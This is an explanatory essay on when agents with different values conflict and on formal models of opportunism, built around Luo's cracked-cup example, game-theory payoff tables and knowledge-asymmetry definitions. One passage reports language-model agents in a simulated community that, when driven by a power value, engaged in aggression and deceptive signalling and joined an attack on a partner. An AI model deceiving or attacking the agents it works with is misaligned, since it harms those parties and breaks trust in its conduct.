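# When agents with different values do not conflict: compatibility of value systems and the prediction of exploitation

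## Different values, shared actions: the question and the basic ideas

Two agents can want different things and still not conflict over a particular action. Their value systems are then compatible with respect to that action. Game theorists and researchers in multi-agent systems (the part of computer science that studies many autonomous agents in one environment) have defined this idea in several ways, which do not always agree. Much of the interest is practical. For example, a marketplace designer deciding where to put inspectors would like to know in advance where one party could profit at another's expense.

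Luo's doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, *A Formal Account of Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems* (2018), starts with the sale of a cup that has a crack at the bottom, which only the seller knows about. The buyer likes the look of the cup, pays for it, and discovers the crack when filling it with water. By then the seller has the money and the buyer has a cup that is no good for drinking.

A second buyer wants a pretty cup to put on a shelf and will never pour anything into it. The crack, the price and the seller's silence are the same as before. This buyer gets the pretty cup they paid for, so by their own standards nothing has gone wrong, and only the buyer who wanted to drink from the cup has a grievance.

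The seller and buyer have different values in both sales. The seller wants money each time, while the buyer wants a usable cup in the first sale and an ornament in the second. Ordinary trade depends on such differences, because people swap things when each prefers what the other has. So a difference in values is not enough to explain the trouble in the first sale, and the question is what else is needed to produce a victim.

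### Agents, values and states

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A state is a description of how things stand at a given moment, such as who holds the cup, whether it is cracked and who holds the money. An action takes the world from one state to another, and that change is called a transition. For simplicity, Luo assumes that each action has only one possible effect in a given state, so selling the cup in that state always leads to the same next state.

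A value is a standard by which an agent prefers some states of the world to others, and it can be as plain as "I have money". An action promotes a value when it changes it from false to true, and demotes a value when it changes it from true to false. Whether an action does either depends on how the value is worded. The cup was already broken before the sale, so "the cup is whole" was false both before and after, and the sale neither promotes nor demotes it. The sale does demote the buyer's value "I do not have a broken cup", which was true until then.

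Luo distinguishes values from goals. A goal is specific, such as earning 1,000 euros next month, while a value such as honesty guides behavior over a long time and in many kinds of situations. A value system consists of all of an agent's values and their order of importance or weights. The order can matter as much as the values themselves. For example, a buyer who cares about both looks and usefulness may be satisfied or aggrieved after the same sale, depending on which matters more to them.

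Game theorists usually work with numbers instead. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define a utility function as a mapping from states of the world to real numbers, where a higher number means the agent likes the state better. In one of their examples, Alice gives an evening at the club a score of 100, but only 10 if Bob, whom she cannot stand, is there too. A utility function can also give high scores to states in which good things happen to other people, so having one does not make Alice selfish.

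Luo prefers ordered values partly because numbers cannot capture everything an agent evaluates. But there is a serious argument for numbers, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed in 1944 that if an agent can rank any two outcomes, never ranks them in a circle, and treats gambles over outcomes in a few consistent ways, then some utility function represents its preferences, and the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. Anyone who rejects numerical values therefore has to say which of these conditions fails.

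Multiplying all of Alice's scores by 1,000, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change the preferences they describe. So a score of 100 for Alice and a score of 100 for Bob don't represent equal amounts of anything, and adding them is meaningless without a further assumption about how to compare the two people.

### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

Where Bob goes affects how good Alice's evening is. Game theory studies choices like this. A game in normal form consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and each player's utility for every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table in which one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell lists the row player's utility followed by the column player's.

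In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The usual example is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, the row player takes both; otherwise, the column player does.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a common-payoff game, the other extreme, both players get the same utility in every cell. For example, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each cares only that they both keep left or both keep right.

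| Choosing a side | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers have no conflicting goals, but they can still crash. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this problem with language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one GPT-3.5 model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another by moving left, as in India. Although the two models had the same objective, they followed different conventions and together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

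According to Hammond and colleagues, the vast majority of real strategic interactions fall between these extremes. Game theorists call these interactions mixed-motive because the players agree about some of the outcomes and disagree about others. In the textbook example, Battle of the Sexes, a wife and husband would much rather see a film together than apart, but each prefers a different film. The wife picks the row in the payoff table.

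| Choosing a film | Her favourite | His favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Her favourite** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **His favourite** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma is also mixed-motive, but the players' interests conflict more. Each player must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

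In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 3 is the reward for joint cooperation, 5 is the temptation to defect alone, 1 is the punishment for joint defection, and 0 is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. Any four numbers ranked in the same order would make the same game. Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better to defect whatever the other does, so they both get 1 when they could have had 3 each.

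Joint defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be a poor outcome. The driving game has two equilibria, one with everyone on the left and one with everyone on the right. The film game has one equilibrium at each film and a third in which each spouse randomly picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. The third gives each spouse an average payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get by going along with the other's choice. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed choices, only one in which both players choose heads or tails at random with equal chances.

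A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and no agent worse off, such as moving from joint defection to joint cooperation. The idea is useful because it avoids the problem of comparing different agents' utilities. Shoham and Leyton-Brown liken utilities to payments in foreign currencies with unknown exchange rates. Receiving 10 units of one currency and 3 of another is better than receiving 9 and 3, whatever the rates are. In a zero-sum game, no outcome allows a Pareto improvement.

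The film game already illustrates much of the puzzle about compatibility. If the couple are at separate films and both go to hers instead, both gain. If they then switch from her film to his, he gains and she loses. Their preferences stay the same throughout, but they conflict only over the second move.

### Divergence and conflict

Divergence is any difference between two agents' value systems. Two agents conflict over an action when it leaves one better off by its own values and the other worse off by its own. People often infer divergence from conflict, or conflict from divergence, but neither implies the other.

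If Ann and Ben play tic-tac-toe, each will describe their goal as "I win", but their interests are directly opposed because "I" refers to a different person depending on who is speaking. Ann wants the states in which Ann gets three in a row, and Ben wants those in which Ben does. Written with names, the two values are "Ann wins" and "Ben wins", which can never both be true. Similarly, when two copies of one game-playing program play each other, they have identical code but aim at different states.

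Hammond and colleagues make this distinction with the words "symmetric" and "identical". Two agents have symmetric objectives if each wants the same prize and only one can have it. Two members of a team that wins or loses together have identical preferences over outcomes, and only identical preferences make a common-payoff game. Hammond and colleagues add that people rarely have identical preferences, since even teammates may each want to score the winning point, whereas designers can easily give several AI systems exactly the same goal. So whether giving everyone the same values would prevent conflict depends a good deal on whether those values are merely described by the same sentence, such as "I want to win the prize", or favor the same states of the world.

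The opposite case is a stamp collector and a gardener. One wants a complete set of stamps and the other wants healthy roses, and it would be hard to find a value they share. But neither one's success affects the other's, and they could live next door to each other for forty years without a single action that helps one and hurts the other. They could also come into conflict, for example if they shared a house and could afford either a greenhouse or a rare stamp but not both. We can't tell from their values alone which will happen.

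Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" in a different sense, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that leaves a possible Pareto improvement unmade. By that definition, joint defection in the prisoner's dilemma is conflict, although neither player has come out ahead of the other. The outcome where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 is not conflict, because the loser could not do better without the winner doing worse. That definition suits the study of waste and failures to cooperate. The cup example needs the narrower sense, because the drinker's complaint is that the seller gained from a deal in which the drinker lost.

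### Three answers and four disputes

The compatibility of two sets of values can be understood in three ways. Under the first, values are compatible with respect to a single action unless the agent who takes it gains while the other loses. The second is the degree to which two agents' preferences agree across all outcomes. *Open problem how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2*, a question on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, treats constant-sum games (zero-sum games, up to a shift in the numbers) as the least aligned case and common-payoff games as the most aligned, and asks for a number to describe the cases in between. Under the third, conflict depends on the situation, so the same two people may quarrel when there is one cup and get along when there are two.

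These answers can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of agents, and four disputes follow from them. One is whether the absence of conflict rules out exploitation. The buyer who wanted an ornament got one, but the seller might have charged an outrageous price, and it is not obvious that a deal from which both sides gain must be fair. Another is whether every difference in values becomes a rivalry once resources run short, since the collector and the gardener have no quarrel while money and space are plentiful.

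These tests are also disputed because they all require someone to know what the agents value, and an outsider often does not. In Luo's own thesis, the chapter that predicts opportunism (roughly, using extra knowledge to profit at another's expense) takes the agents' value systems as given, while the chapter on eliminating it treats them as unknown to the designer.

A final question is whether an agent's values predict how it will treat others. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes communities of language-model agents in which agents whose values included benevolence shared resources and built lasting ties. In a run without benevolence, one agent cooperated half-heartedly with a partner and later joined an attack on it. These results fit the idea that values predict conduct. But removing the value of power, which had pushed agents towards aggression and deceptive signalling, did not automatically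 restore healthy cooperation. The agents enforced equality so strictly that they had little reason to expand, and their community continued to decline.

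## Compatibility judged one action at a time

On the narrowest view of compatibility, two sets of values are compatible or incompatible only with respect to a particular action. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*. Someone who cares about both frugality and quality can buy a flimsy plastic table for $100 or a sturdy wooden one for $200. Buying the plastic table serves frugality but not quality. If the shop then halves the price of the wooden table, buying it serves both. The buyer's values are the same before and after the discount, so we can't tell from the values alone whether they conflict.

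The same is true of two people, which matters to anyone trying to prevent exploitation. Luo proves that opportunism can't occur between agents with identical value systems. Different values are still a poor warning sign, because a marketplace that sent inspectors wherever values differ would have to inspect almost every sale.

Judging single actions also takes less information. We need to know whether each agent gains or loses by its own standards, but not by how much, so we don't have to put their utilities on a common scale to weigh one agent's gain against another's loss.

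### From a list of values to a verdict

Many researchers in this field assume that values let an agent compare two states of the world and so decide which of two actions is better. Sierra (2021) states this assumption explicitly. But one action usually affects several values at once, some for the better and some for the worse. In *Reasoning about Opportunistic Propensity in Multi-agent Systems*, Luo, Meyer and Knobbout give one way to get from a list of values to a single verdict.

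Luo and colleagues write each value as a formula in a logical language. The simplest formula is a statement p that is true or false in each state, such as "the seller has the money". The language also has "not" (¬), "or" and "and" (∧), as well as K for "the agent knows that" and ⟨a⟩ for "action a is available and leads to a state in which". Kp can express the value of knowing something, and ⟨a⟩p ∧ ⟨b⟩¬p can express freedom of choice, because the agent could bring about either p or its opposite. They add that many formulas would not make sense as values.

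A value system is a finite list of such formulas, ranked by importance with no ties. If an agent cares equally about two values, or can't compare them, Luo suggests treating them as a single value. But suppose a gardener cares equally about healthy roses and a green lawn, and we merge the two into "the roses are healthy and the lawn is green". While the lawn is brown, the merged value is false even if the roses are healthy, so curing the roses promotes nothing. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) avoids this problem by allowing ties.

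Promotion (a change from false to true) and demotion (the reverse) are then short formulas:

promoted(v, a) = ¬v ∧ ⟨a⟩v

demoted(v, a) = v ∧ ⟨a⟩¬v

To deal with several changes at once, Luo and colleagues look only at the most important value that changes. If V[0] is the least important value on agent i's list, V[1] the next, and so on, then for a change from state s to state s′:

highest(i, s, s′) = V[j], where j is the smallest number such that every value above V[j] has the same truth value in s and s′

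You go down the list from the top until you reach a value that the action changes. The agent gains if the action promotes that value and loses if the action demotes it. If nothing on the list changes, the function returns the least important value, which hasn't changed either, so the agent is indifferent. Luo shows that these preferences can rank any two states and never form a cycle.

The ranking orders states like binary numbers if we write 1 for each true value and 0 for each false one, with the most important value first. For an agent with three values, the state 100 beats the state 011, just as four is greater than three. Luo doesn't draw this comparison, but it follows from the definitions. It means that a utility function can reproduce the ranking exactly by giving the values weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, from least to most important, since each weight is greater than all the smaller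 ones combined. Luo prefers an ordered list to numbers, but the list is equivalent to these weights, at least for choices without gambles.

Luo's thesis uses all this to define compatibility. Suppose agent i performs action a, which takes the world from s to s′. Let v be the most important value that changes for i, and w the most important value that changes for another agent, j. The two agents' value systems are compatible with respect to this transition if and only if

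¬(promoted(v, a) ∧ demoted(w, a))

In other words, the action does not make i better off while making j worse off. The definition covers only value systems that differ, because identical ones always pass the test. In that case v and w would be the same formula, which can't go from false to true and from true to false in one step. Values are compared after the names are filled in, so if Ann wants to win, Ben has the same value only if he also wants Ann to win.

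### The cup with full lists of values

In Luo's version of the cup sale, each party has one relevant value. The longer lists in this table are not in the thesis, but they show how the rule selects between values.

| Agent | Values, most important first | First value to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Has the money; has the cup | Has the money: false to true | Gains |
| Buyer who wants to drink | Has no broken cup; has a pretty cup; still has the price of the cup | Has no broken cup: true to false | Loses |
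| Buyer who wants an ornament | Has a pretty cup; still has the price of the cup | Has a pretty cup: false to true | Gains |

The seller's values are therefore incompatible with the drinker's with respect to this sale, and compatible with those of the buyer who wants an ornament. If the seller sells the drinker a sound cup instead, "has no broken cup" stays true, so the first value to change is "has a pretty cup", which the sale promotes. The drinker gains, and the seller's and drinker's values are compatible with respect to that sale. This is the best evidence for judging compatibility one action at a time, since changing only the cup reverses the verdict.

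A lot depends on how we word the values. In Luo's diagram of the ornament sale, "pretty cup" is true both before and after, as if it described the cup rather than what the buyer owns. This makes the buyer indifferent instead of better off, though the sale is still compatible. The wording of the seller's value matters more. If it is "I have money", only a seller who was penniless before the sale gains from it. For a seller who already has savings, the value is true throughout, so the sale does not promote it, and the test counts selling the cracked cup to the drinker as compatible even though the seller is swindling the drinker.

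We could fix this by changing the value to "I have the price of this cup". A more general fix is to stop treating values as simply true or false. In *Social Practices* (2022), each value is an ordering of states, and an action promotes the value if it leads to a state higher in that ordering. If the seller ranks states by wealth, every profitable sale promotes the value, however rich the seller already is. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* attaches promotion and demotion to the transitions between states. In its example, crossing a road away from the crosswalk demotes safety. This is useful for values that concern how someone does something, since the pedestrian may reach the other side unharmed.

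### Only one combination fails

Two agents can each gain or lose, which gives four combinations. The verdicts below come from applying Luo's formula to variations on the cup sale.

| Actor | Other agent | Compatible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Gains | Yes | The seller sells the cracked cup to the buyer who wants an ornament |
| Gains | Loses | No | The seller sells the cracked cup to the drinker |
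| Loses | Gains | Yes | The seller gives the cup away to the buyer who wants an ornament |
| Loses | Loses | Yes | The seller hands the drinker the cracked cup and gets a forged banknote for it |

If we also allow for indifference there are nine combinations, and eight of them are compatible.

Luo's test depends on which agent is acting. In the usual sense, an action creates a conflict when one agent gains and the other loses, whichever of them acted. A gift that leaves the giver worse off is a conflict in that sense, but it passes Luo's test. Luo says that a closely related definition, "value opposition", covers only one direction for the sake of simplicity. Anyone applying the test has to put the acting agent first.

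Suppose the drinker now brings back the cracked cup and takes the money out of the till. The drinker gains by acting and the seller loses, so the refund is incompatible, just as a swindle would be. The formula compares the situation just before an action with the one just after, and does not include what either party was owed.

Luo's definition also counts mutual loss as compatible, which helps to identify actions that cannot be opportunistic. In Luo's model agents can always do nothing, so a rational agent won't choose an action that it knows will make it worse off, and a search for opportunism can leave out mutual loss. The label is still odd, because Luo introduces compatibility as the ability of things to exist or work together without problems or conflict, and two neighbors who bankrupt each other in court do not fit that description.

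Preventing harm in general would require a broader test. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) defines compatibility as a relation between an action and a single agent's values. For example, suppose an agent favors two facts, p1 and p2, and is in a state where p1 and p3 hold. An action that results in p1 and p2 is compatible with the agent's values, and one that results in p2 and p3 is not. If we applied a test like this to each party separately, the deal with the forged banknote would fail for both.

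Luo's model also has only one agent acting at a time. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, deal with the harder situation in which the effect of an action depends partly on what somebody else chooses. The prisoner's dilemma is like this, but we can still run Luo's test on it by letting the players change their moves one after the other:

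- Both players are cooperating and get 3 each. One defects and gets 5, while the other drops to 0. This is incompatible.
- The other player now defects too and goes from 0 to 1, while the first drops from 5 to 1. This is incompatible as well.
- From joint defection, one player returns to cooperating and drops from 1 to 0, while the other rises to 5. This is compatible.
- The other player then cooperates too and drops from 5 to 3, while the first rises from 0 to 3. This is also compatible.

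Every step away from cooperation fails the test and every step back toward it passes, which seems right. But each step back leaves the player who takes it worse off. Compatibility between two agents' values with respect to an action doesn't give either agent a reason to perform it.

### Is the most important value enough?

A third buyer wants to drink from the cup but cares more about its looks. From most to least important, this buyer's values are "has a pretty cup", "has no broken cup" and "still has the price of the cup". Buying the cracked cup makes the first value true and the other two false. Read as a binary number, the buyer's state rises from 011 (three) to 100 (four), so the buyer counts as better off. The sale is therefore compatible, even though the seller hid a crack that the buyer cared about. The verdict would be the same if the buyer had ten more values ranked below beauty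 and the sale demoted all of them.

This verdict has some merit. The buyer ranks a pretty, sound cup first, a pretty, cracked cup second, and no cup last. They are therefore better off than if they had bought nothing, and worse off only than if they had received the sound cup they thought they were buying. Which comparison is right is a separate question. But the verdict assumes that beauty matters more to this buyer than all their lower-ranked values combined, and very few people care that much about how a cup looks.

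Luo and colleagues choose the rule because opportunists ignore other people's interests rather than just giving them less weight. Those interests rank low among an opportunist's values, and the rule makes lower values irrelevant as soon as a higher one changes. That is a reasonable description of the seller. But the definition of compatibility applies the same rule to the buyer, who isn't an opportunist, and they give no reason to think that victims ignore their own lesser values. Using the strict order for the actor and a less strict rule for the other agent would fit the argument better.

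Luo's thesis mentions an alternative, which is to give each value a weight, add the weights of the values that an action promotes, and subtract the weights of those it demotes. Luo suggests using the values' positions in the list as the weights. The thesis doesn't work through an example, but a good one is the third buyer, for whom the sale promotes beauty and demotes soundness and price.

| Weights for beauty, soundness, price | Total for the buyer | Buyer | Sale compatible? |
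|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 (equivalent to the strict order) | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 | Gains | Yes |
| 2, 1, 0 (positions counted from 0, as Luo does) | 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 | Gains | Yes |
| 3, 2, 1 (positions counted from 1) | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 | Indifferent | Yes |
| 4, 3, 2 (positions counted from 2) | 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 | Loses | No |

The seller gains with any of these ways of counting, so the last column depends only on the buyer. The buyer's result depends on which number we start counting from, which should be irrelevant. The sale promotes one value and demotes two, so raising every weight by 1 lowers the total by 1. A ranking of values doesn't contain enough information for a sum. We would also need to know how much more the buyer cares about beauty than about soundness, for example from how much extra they would pay for each.

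The results for the first two buyers depend less on the choice of weights. The drinker loses with all four kinds, and the buyer who wants an ornament always gains. So the strict order gives good answers when the most important value also determines the outcome, but becomes unreliable when an action promotes a favorite value and works against several others.

Recent work on learning people's values from their choices uses weights to represent how important each value is. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that an agent's overall preference is a weighted sum of how well its behavior agrees with each value, with all weights positive. An agent can therefore think one value more important than another and still accept a small loss on the first for a large gain on the second. Because the weights can't be negative, the model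 leaves out agents who want to demote a value. It could not easily represent a vandal who likes cups to be broken, unless "the cup is broken" were listed as a separate value.

### When the harm takes several steps

Luo points out that a series of actions can be opportunistic even if no single action in it is. Luo's example is a free rider in a large population, who enjoys a public good without paying for it. Each unpaid share is so small that the others don't notice it, but eventually the total is large enough to matter. Luo compares this to the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand one by one.

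The test can miss harm even when everybody notices it. Suppose a landlord removes a tenant's boiler on Monday and sells it on Tuesday. The landlord wants the money and the tenant wants a warm flat. On Monday the tenant loses, but the landlord hasn't gained anything yet, so the removal is compatible. On Tuesday the landlord gains, but the tenant is already cold and loses nothing more, so the sale is compatible. If we treat the two days as one action, the landlord gains and the tenant loses, so the action is incompatible.

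This is a serious problem for a marketplace that checks one action at a time, because a dishonest agent could split a fraud into a harmful step and a profitable step. The marketplace could instead compare the beginning of the series with the end, but then somebody has to decide where the series begins and ends. If the drinker buys the cracked cup on Monday and gets a full refund on Friday, nothing has changed by the end and the sale looks fine. If we stop on Thursday, it looks like a swindle. Luo's account of opportunism over several actions covers this case by requiring that the opportunist not make up for the victim's loss later in the series.

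The test can also cover people who take no part in an action. Luo mentions a friend of the buyer who hears about the cracked cup and is angry with the seller. If "my friend has no broken cup" is the most important value that changes for this friend, the seller's values are also incompatible with the friend's. To approve an action completely, we would need to compare the actor's values with those of everyone who cares about the result.

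### Values that are always opposed

Chhogyal and colleagues argue that some values conflict whatever anyone does. If they are right, we can sometimes say that two value systems are incompatible without mentioning an action. Chhogyal and colleagues also criticize most earlier work, including that of Luo and colleagues, for treating values as abstract items in an order of preference and giving little attention to the values themselves.

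In their model, every value has a level, which an action can raise, lower or leave unchanged. Two values conflict with respect to an action in a given state if the action raises one and lowers the other, and they conform if it raises both or lowers both. As in Luo's definition, an action that lowers both values doesn't create a conflict. But here it doesn't matter which value rises and which falls, and the two values can belong to one person, as frugality and quality did in the furniture shop.

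Two values are inherently conflicting if, for every action in every state where it is possible, they either conflict or both stay the same. They are inherently conforming if, in all those cases, they either conform or both stay the same. Chhogyal and colleagues require every value to change under at least one action in at least one state, so that values don't qualify merely because nothing ever affects them.

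They then prove that two values which are both inherently opposed to a third must inherently conform with each other. Any action that raises the third value lowers both of the others, any action that lowers it raises both, and any action that leaves it unchanged leaves both unchanged, so the two always move together.

Chhogyal and colleagues conclude from this that we may as well treat two such values as one, since they have the same relations to every other value. They admit that this could be contentious. One objection is that two values can always rise together even if one rises a little and the other a lot, and somebody with weighted values would care about the difference. Still, once we merge such values, each value has at most one inherent opposite, and we can use a simple test for whole sets of values. A set is inconsistent if it contains both a value and its inherent opposite. Two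 sets conflict if one contains a value and the other contains its inherent opposite.

This test doesn't refer to any action, but it misses many conflicts. "The seller has the money" and "the buyer has no broken cup" conflict when the cup is cracked but not when it is sound, so they are not inherently opposed. The seller and the buyer have no conflict by the test for whole sets, yet the buyer still ends up with a cup that leaks.

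A related paper, *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019), estimates agent A's trust in agent B as the number of values they share minus the number of A's values that B's values oppose. In one example, A and B share two values, and two of B's other values both oppose a single value of A's, so A's trust in B is 2 − 1 = 1. The paper doesn't calculate the reverse, but by the same formula B's trust in A is 2 − 2 = 0. These results also depend on the action, because the formula includes only the values relevant to the task. Someone buying furniture, for example, might care about how well it works and not about its beauty. The model ignores the possibility, acknowledged in a footnote, that the same two values might conflict in one context and not in another.

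Real examples of inherently opposed values are hard to find. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* proposes a free market and a regulated economy, because a law that raises tariffs promotes regulation and demotes the free market. But a regulator that breaks up a cartel increases regulation and, by many people's standards, makes the market freer. The paper's other example is the pro-choice and pro-life positions on abortion. Banning abortion promotes one at the expense of the other, but paid parental leave could appeal to both sides, since it could make continuing a pregnancy easier while leaving every legal choice open.

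If a free market is defined as a market without regulation, the cartel example doesn't count, and the two values are opposed by definition, as any statement and its negation are. Chhogyal and colleagues don't want to rely on this, since it would give every value an opposite. They say that "healthy lifestyle" has no natural opposite, because nobody holds "unhealthy lifestyle" as a value. A real case therefore needs one person who wants something and another who wants it not to happen. Such people are easy to find. If one campaigner wants a dam in a valley and another wants no dam there, no action can please both of them on that point. But the dam is what Luo would call a goal, since it is specific to a time and a place. The campaigners' underlying values might be cheap electricity and unspoiled countryside, and an offshore wind farm could serve both.

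Inherent opposition also depends on which actions are possible. In matching pennies, each player's winnings rise exactly when the other's fall, so the two are inherently opposed if all anyone can do is play. They are no longer inherently opposed if a passer-by can give each of them a coin, because then both can gain. Rules can also change which actions are possible. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra analyze whether several values are compatible under a fixed set of norms. This is broader than judging a single action, but the result could still change for the same values under different norms.

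## Predicting exploitation from values and unequal knowledge

The seller of the cracked cup has a chance to profit at the drinker's expense because their values are incompatible with respect to the sale. Whether the seller is likely to take it also depends on what each of them knows and what else the seller could do. A drinker who has noticed the crack can walk away, and a seller who can get the same price from someone who wants an ornament has less reason to cheat. Luo and colleagues combine values, knowledge and alternatives to predict opportunism, which is exploitation that depends on knowing more than the victim.

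### Self-interest with guile

In *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993), the economist Oliver Williamson describes opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile", a definition that dates from 1975. A seller who charges as much as the market will bear is acting out of ordinary self-interest, and becomes opportunistic by also hiding the crack. Withholding part of the truth is enough to count as guile, so a seller can be opportunistic without lying.

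Williamson uses the idea to explain why businesses write long contracts, or make things themselves instead of buying them. No contract can cover everything that might happen. This wouldn't matter if everyone kept their word, because the two sides could promise to share all relevant information and to cooperate if something unexpected came up. Some people break such promises, so businesses look for better protection.

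Critics complained that the theory treated everyone as a cheat. Williamson replied that most people give little thought to opportunism most of the time, and that safeguards protect this majority from a determined minority. *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* (Hodgson, 2004) quotes an earlier version of his reply, from 1979, in which he said that some people are less opportunistic than others, but that it is hard to identify them in advance and most of them would cheat for a large enough gain. This is a good reason to take precautions, but a marketplace can't use it to decide which sales to inspect.

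Other critics told a story about two hikers who wake to find a tiger near their tent. One reaches for his running shoes, because he only has to outrun his companion. *The hikers & the tiger* reproduces Williamson's 1996 answer that a sensible hiker would have considered this before setting out. He would first look for companions with good reputations. If he could find only companions with bad reputations, he might cancel the trip or choose a safer route. With strangers, he would put some resources into learning about them. Lumineau and Verbeke (2016), in *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat*, find much of the criticism credible but say that decades of it have produced little progress towards an alternative.

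Hodgson objects instead that agreements also fail when nobody is being opportunistic. For example, a boss in America told a British assistant to "post" a document, meaning on the company notice board, but the assistant took this to mean "mail it". People can make mistakes when they word, interpret or carry out instructions. Even an employee who deliberately disobeys may do so for moral rather than selfish reasons. So one party's loss in a deal is poor evidence that the other was opportunistic.

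Luo and colleagues ask when an agent has both the ability and the desire to be opportunistic towards a particular other agent, rather than assuming that people are opportunistic in general. The ability comes from unequal knowledge and the desire from the agent's values.

### What each agent knows

The knowledge set K(i, s) contains every state that agent i thinks might be the actual one when the actual state is s. The agent knows a statement if it is true in all of these states. The actual state is always among them, so no agent can know a false statement.

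Let s₁ be the pre-sale state in which the cup is cracked, and s₂ the same state with a sound cup. The seller has examined the cup, so when it is cracked the seller's knowledge set is {s₁}. The drinker can't tell the two states apart, so the drinker's knowledge set is {s₁, s₂}.

There is a knowledge asymmetry about a statement φ if agent i knows φ, agent j does not, and i knows that j does not:

KnowAsym(i, j, φ) = Kᵢφ ∧ ¬Kⱼφ ∧ Kᵢ¬Kⱼφ

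Now let φ be the statement that action a makes i better off and j worse off. In the earlier notation, φ is promoted(v, a) ∧ demoted(w, a), where v and w are the most important values that change for i and for j. Opportunism is then a knowledge asymmetry about φ:

Opportunism(i, j, a) = KnowAsym(i, j, promoted(v, a) ∧ demoted(w, a))

Selling the cracked cup to the drinker fits this definition. The statement φ is true in s₁ and false in s₂, so the seller knows it and the drinker doesn't. A seller who had never looked at the cup would have the same knowledge set as the drinker, and the same sale would be an accident. This deals with some of Hodgson's cases, because an agent who harms someone through a misunderstanding doesn't know they are doing it.

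The formula is broader than Williamson's phrase in one respect, since it doesn't mention guile. Suppose a baker secretly plans to open a shop beside an older bakery, knowing it will take the older bakery's customers. The baker gains, the rival loses, and the rival doesn't know it yet. By the formula this is opportunism, but most people would call it competition. Luo discusses intention explicitly in an earlier chapter, but here assumes that rational agents always mean to promote their own values. That assumption doesn't distinguish the baker from the seller, because both mean to make money.

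Because φ has two halves, agent j fails to know φ if they are ignorant of either one. Suppose someone does a friend a favor by taking a broken cup, without knowing that a third person has paid the friend to get rid of it. They know they are getting a broken cup but not that the friend profits, so this also counts as opportunism under the formula.

### Which actions a rational agent might choose

An agent can choose only among actions that it knows it can take. Luo and colleagues give the example of someone who is holding a phone but can't call a person because they don't know the number. Formally, if Ac(s) is the set of actions that are possible in state s, the actions that agent i knows to be available are those possible in every state in i's knowledge set:

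Ac(i, s) = the intersection of Ac(t) for all t in K(i, s)

Ac(i, s) is the set of actions available to agent i in state s, and it always includes doing nothing. Action a′ dominates action a if the agent prefers every state that might result from a′ to every state that might result from a. The agent's rational alternatives are the actions in Ac(i, s) that no other action in the set dominates.

In one example, an agent has three values and only the least important is true at the start. If we write the states as binary numbers again, the agent is at 001. One action leads to 100 and another to 011. The first dominates both the second and doing nothing, so it is the only rational alternative. A third action is possible in the actual state, but not in another state that the agent can't rule out. The agent therefore doesn't know that this action is available, and we leave it out however good its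 result would be.

In the workshop paper by Luo and colleagues, an action a′ dominates an action a if the results of a′ are at least as good as those of a. Two actions with equally good results would then dominate each other, so an agent with only those two options would have no rational alternatives. Luo's thesis avoids this problem by requiring the results of a′ to be strictly better.

Even so, the test eliminates very few actions when agents are uncertain. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but its worst result (1) is not better than the best result of cooperating (3), so by this test defecting does not dominate cooperating. Luo considers comparing actions one possible state at a time, which would give the usual answer, but prefers the stricter test because it is tied to dominated strategies in game theory. This is an odd reason, since game theorists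 normally compare strategies case by case. The stricter test leaves more actions on the list of rational alternatives, so a marketplace using it will get more warnings than it needs.

### The conditions for opportunism

Luo and colleagues put these pieces together in their Theorem 1. An opportunistic action a towards agent j is among agent i's rational alternatives in state s if and only if:

1. ∀t ∈ K(i, s): φ is true at t, and ∃t ∈ K(j, s): φ is false at t
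2. s ≺ᵢ s⟨a⟩ and s⟨a⟩ ≺ⱼ s
3. ¬∃a′ ∈ Ac(i, s): a′ ≠ a and a′ dominates a

Here s⟨a⟩ is the state that results from the action, and ≺ᵢ means that agent i prefers the state on the right to the one on the left. In words, the actor knows that they will gain and the other will lose, while the other doesn't know this. Both the gain and the loss do occur, and the actor has no available action that is certain to turn out better.

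The third condition can protect the drinker even from a seller who puts money first. If the seller also cares a little about having a good name, and a buyer who wants an ornament offers the same price, then selling to that buyer dominates swindling the drinker, because it brings in the same money and keeps the seller's good name.

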